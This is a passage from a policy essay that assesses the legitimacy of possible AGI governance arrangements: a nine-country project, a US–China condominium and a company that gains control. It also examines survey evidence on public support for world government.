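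The project is weak on integrity. Its stated aim is to benefit all humanity, yet Forethought admits that the project's membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Forethought defends the restricted membership as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. That argument is honest, but the project would have to show through its conduct that outsiders' interests count, for instance by publishing how much of the profit reached them.

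Transparency conflicts most directly with the design, because the project needs extreme secrecy to keep its models from being stolen. It could keep the weights secret and still publish the principles it gives its AI, how each member voted and the results of safety tests. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the AI was using the published principles. Otherwise they would have to trust the project's claims.

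### How many people, and which ones?

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that avoiding a dictatorship matters much more than including every country. They are measuring moral diversity and are concerned with how well the long-term future goes. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is eight tenfold increases, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

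A random sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who holds any given view shared by 1% of humanity, since the chance of missing it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Including the other 8 billion people would add few common views.

But the nine founders aren't a random sample. They have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity, and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. A view held by half a billion Hindus or Muslims might have very few supporters among the founders' voters. A smaller group drawn from every region would probably be more diverse than a larger group of rich allies.

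People can also be represented without having influence. The United States could decide most questions alone, so on those questions the plan effectively represents only its 340 million people.

The argument also has little to do with the right to rule. If someone in Nigeria must obey a project in which she has no say, her complaint is just as strong after another 100 million Europeans join. MacAskill and Hadshar rightly point out that neither arrangement represents most beings whose interests matter, because they include future people, animals and perhaps digital minds. That is a reason to protect those beings under either arrangement, but it doesn't justify leaving out people who can already speak for themselves.

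They also worry that including everyone could make authoritarianism more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. But people's views on government at home may not carry over to a global body. In the surveys described below, support for a world government was generally higher in less free countries.

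MacAskill and Hadshar object to giving every country one vote because about 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The count of 100 countries seems too high, since a country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to reach that ratio, and only about 60 UN members are that small. The objection still holds, because those 60 countries have less than 1% of the world's people but would have almost a third of the votes.

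The same objection applies to Forethought's own plan, which distributes votes by investment. The United States would have 52 votes for 340 million people, and the other eight founders would have 15 votes between them for about 420 million. Each American would therefore have, on average, roughly four times the voting power of a citizen of another founding country. Forethought justifies this on grounds of feasibility and may be right, but the allocation is a concession to American power rather than a democratic principle.

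### Joint rule by the United States and China

Suppose instead that Washington and Beijing agreed to control advanced AI together and made everyone else follow their rules. Historians call this kind of joint rule a condominium. It would fail the consent test because China isn't a democracy, and India, Japan and the European democracies would be subject to rules they had no part in making. It would also fail the simpler test of state consent, because a treaty between two countries doesn't bind the rest.

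The condominium's strongest claim to legitimacy is comparative benefit. If the realistic alternative were a race ending in war or in AI that nobody controlled, a condominium might save more lives than any other arrangement. Buchanan and Keohane's exception for grim circumstances could then apply, but only if the two governments were willing and able to correct the deficiency. A public timetable for admitting other countries to the council would be evidence of that. The exception would no longer apply if the council could admit others but never did.

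Whether the two countries pass the human rights test depends on what they do. If they only limited training runs, they might not violate anyone's basic rights. They would violate basic rights if they bombed a third country's data centre, or if each helped the other silence dissidents in exchange for cooperation on AI.

The two governments would fail on integrity if they restricted everyone else while exempting themselves. Many countries without nuclear weapons already make a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 the nuclear powers that signed it promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and these countries think those powers have not kept that promise.

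Outsiders would also struggle to check the arrangement. The two governments might verify each other well but keep the process and findings secret. American journalists and campaigners could investigate their own government, but independent groups in China have much less freedom to investigate theirs. Letting inspectors from other countries watch the verification would help, even if those countries had no vote.

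All this is much less worrying if the condominium covers only one subject. For example, two powers need a weaker justification to ban the largest training runs than to decide how everyone may use AI.

### A company that gains control

A company that gained control of the world through AI would have no government's consent to rule. Its home government's permission to build AI would not include permission to govern. Customers agree to its terms of service, but this is like joining a club and gives the company no authority over people who never joined.

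A company that ruled the world might rule kindly and cure diseases, so it could pass the human rights test and provide real benefits. But nothing would require it to keep doing so, and it would pass the comparative benefit test only if no government could replace it without a disaster. MacAskill and Hadshar note that corporate structures were not designed to govern political power and have never been tested for it, and that governments have far more legitimacy. Even if the chief executive did not seize power, they warn, it would rest with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

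A company can be very accountable, with audits, board meetings and published accounts, but only to its investors. This is Buchanan and Keohane's point about the World Bank in a more extreme form. The East India Company governed much of India in this way for about a century, until the British government took over in 1858 after a rebellion. British rule was not legitimate by these tests either, since Indians had not consented to it.

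### What people say they want

The sociological test requires evidence about what people believe. In the largest study, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They asked randomly assigned groups about different versions of a world government. One version had no details. Another was democratic, with elections or other ways for citizens to take part. A third had "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept everything else. A fourth was both democratic and limited to global issues. Respondents chose from six answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

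| Version of world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

The combined version had majority support in every country except the United States, where 55% opposed it. Support was between 75% and 82% in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, 71% in China and 56% in Russia.

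Some of these figures are uncertain. Of 1,063 Americans in the sample, 328 did not answer the question about world government. If the rest were divided equally between the four versions, about 180 people judged each one, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The 55% could therefore be an even split, but the 70% of Americans who rejected the version without details were clearly a majority. China and India make up two thirds of the population-weighted results, based on samples of 1,263 and 1,034 people. The respondents came from online panels, which miss people without internet access.

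American opinion has varied with the question asked. In the 1951 poll, more people supported than opposed turning the United Nations into a world government. *Is World Government Inevitable?* also cites a 1993 telephone poll in which 58% of 1,200 Americans said a limited, democratic world government would be essential or helpful for practical law enforcement. A world federalist organisation paid for the 1993 poll, and the question mentioned a benefit but no drawbacks.

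People can want a stronger United Nations and still oppose a world government, but the same post treats a 2006–07 poll about the UN as a sign that much of the world favours world government. Interviewers spoke to 21,890 people in 19 countries, and large majorities wanted the UN to have a standing peacekeeping force, regulate the arms trade and investigate human rights abuses.

Questions about particular rules are more useful for judging a treaty. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, asked people in six countries to choose between versions of the organisation that differed in nine ways. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* describes the results from 7,610 people surveyed in 2019. The least popular option in every country was to make decisions binding only on members that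 accept them, which is close to the standard of state consent. Respondents preferred binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters, and a directly elected second chamber. But people in China, Russia and the United States tended to want their own country to keep its veto.

That preference matters for AI because citizens of the two countries whose consent is most needed may like the idea of binding rules but still want their own government to be able to block them.

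There is less direct evidence about AI. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Someone can believe that and still oppose letting foreign inspectors into American data centres. A better poll would ask about specific concessions, such as whether people would accept those inspectors if China did the same and if other countries could outvote the United States.

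### What popular support does not prove

Even an accurate poll showing 90% support would not establish a right to rule. The other 10% might be a minority that the authority persecutes, and the 90% might not know about it. Public belief can also differ from expert judgement in either direction. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people in the same 17 countries do not regard global governance as highly undemocratic, although many scholars do.

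Support for one institution also doesn't carry over to another. Respondents who favoured a democratic world government were not endorsing a coalition of nine countries, much less a condominium or a company. Nobody asked them to accept taxes, military service or defeat in a global vote either. Of those who supported the combined version when countries counted equally, a quarter did so strongly and two fifths chose "somewhat support".

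People who express support for global policies in surveys may be sincere. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes experiments on a global climate scheme that would cost Americans and western Europeans money. The researchers found no sign that people were pretending to support it to look good, and six in ten preferred a political programme that included it. But politicians rarely advocate such schemes, so public support doesn't show that governments will act.

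Support for a proposal can also fall once it is written out in detail and people campaign against it. In late 2004, polls in France showed a clear majority in favour of the European Union's draft constitution. After a long campaign, 55% of French voters rejected it in May 2005.
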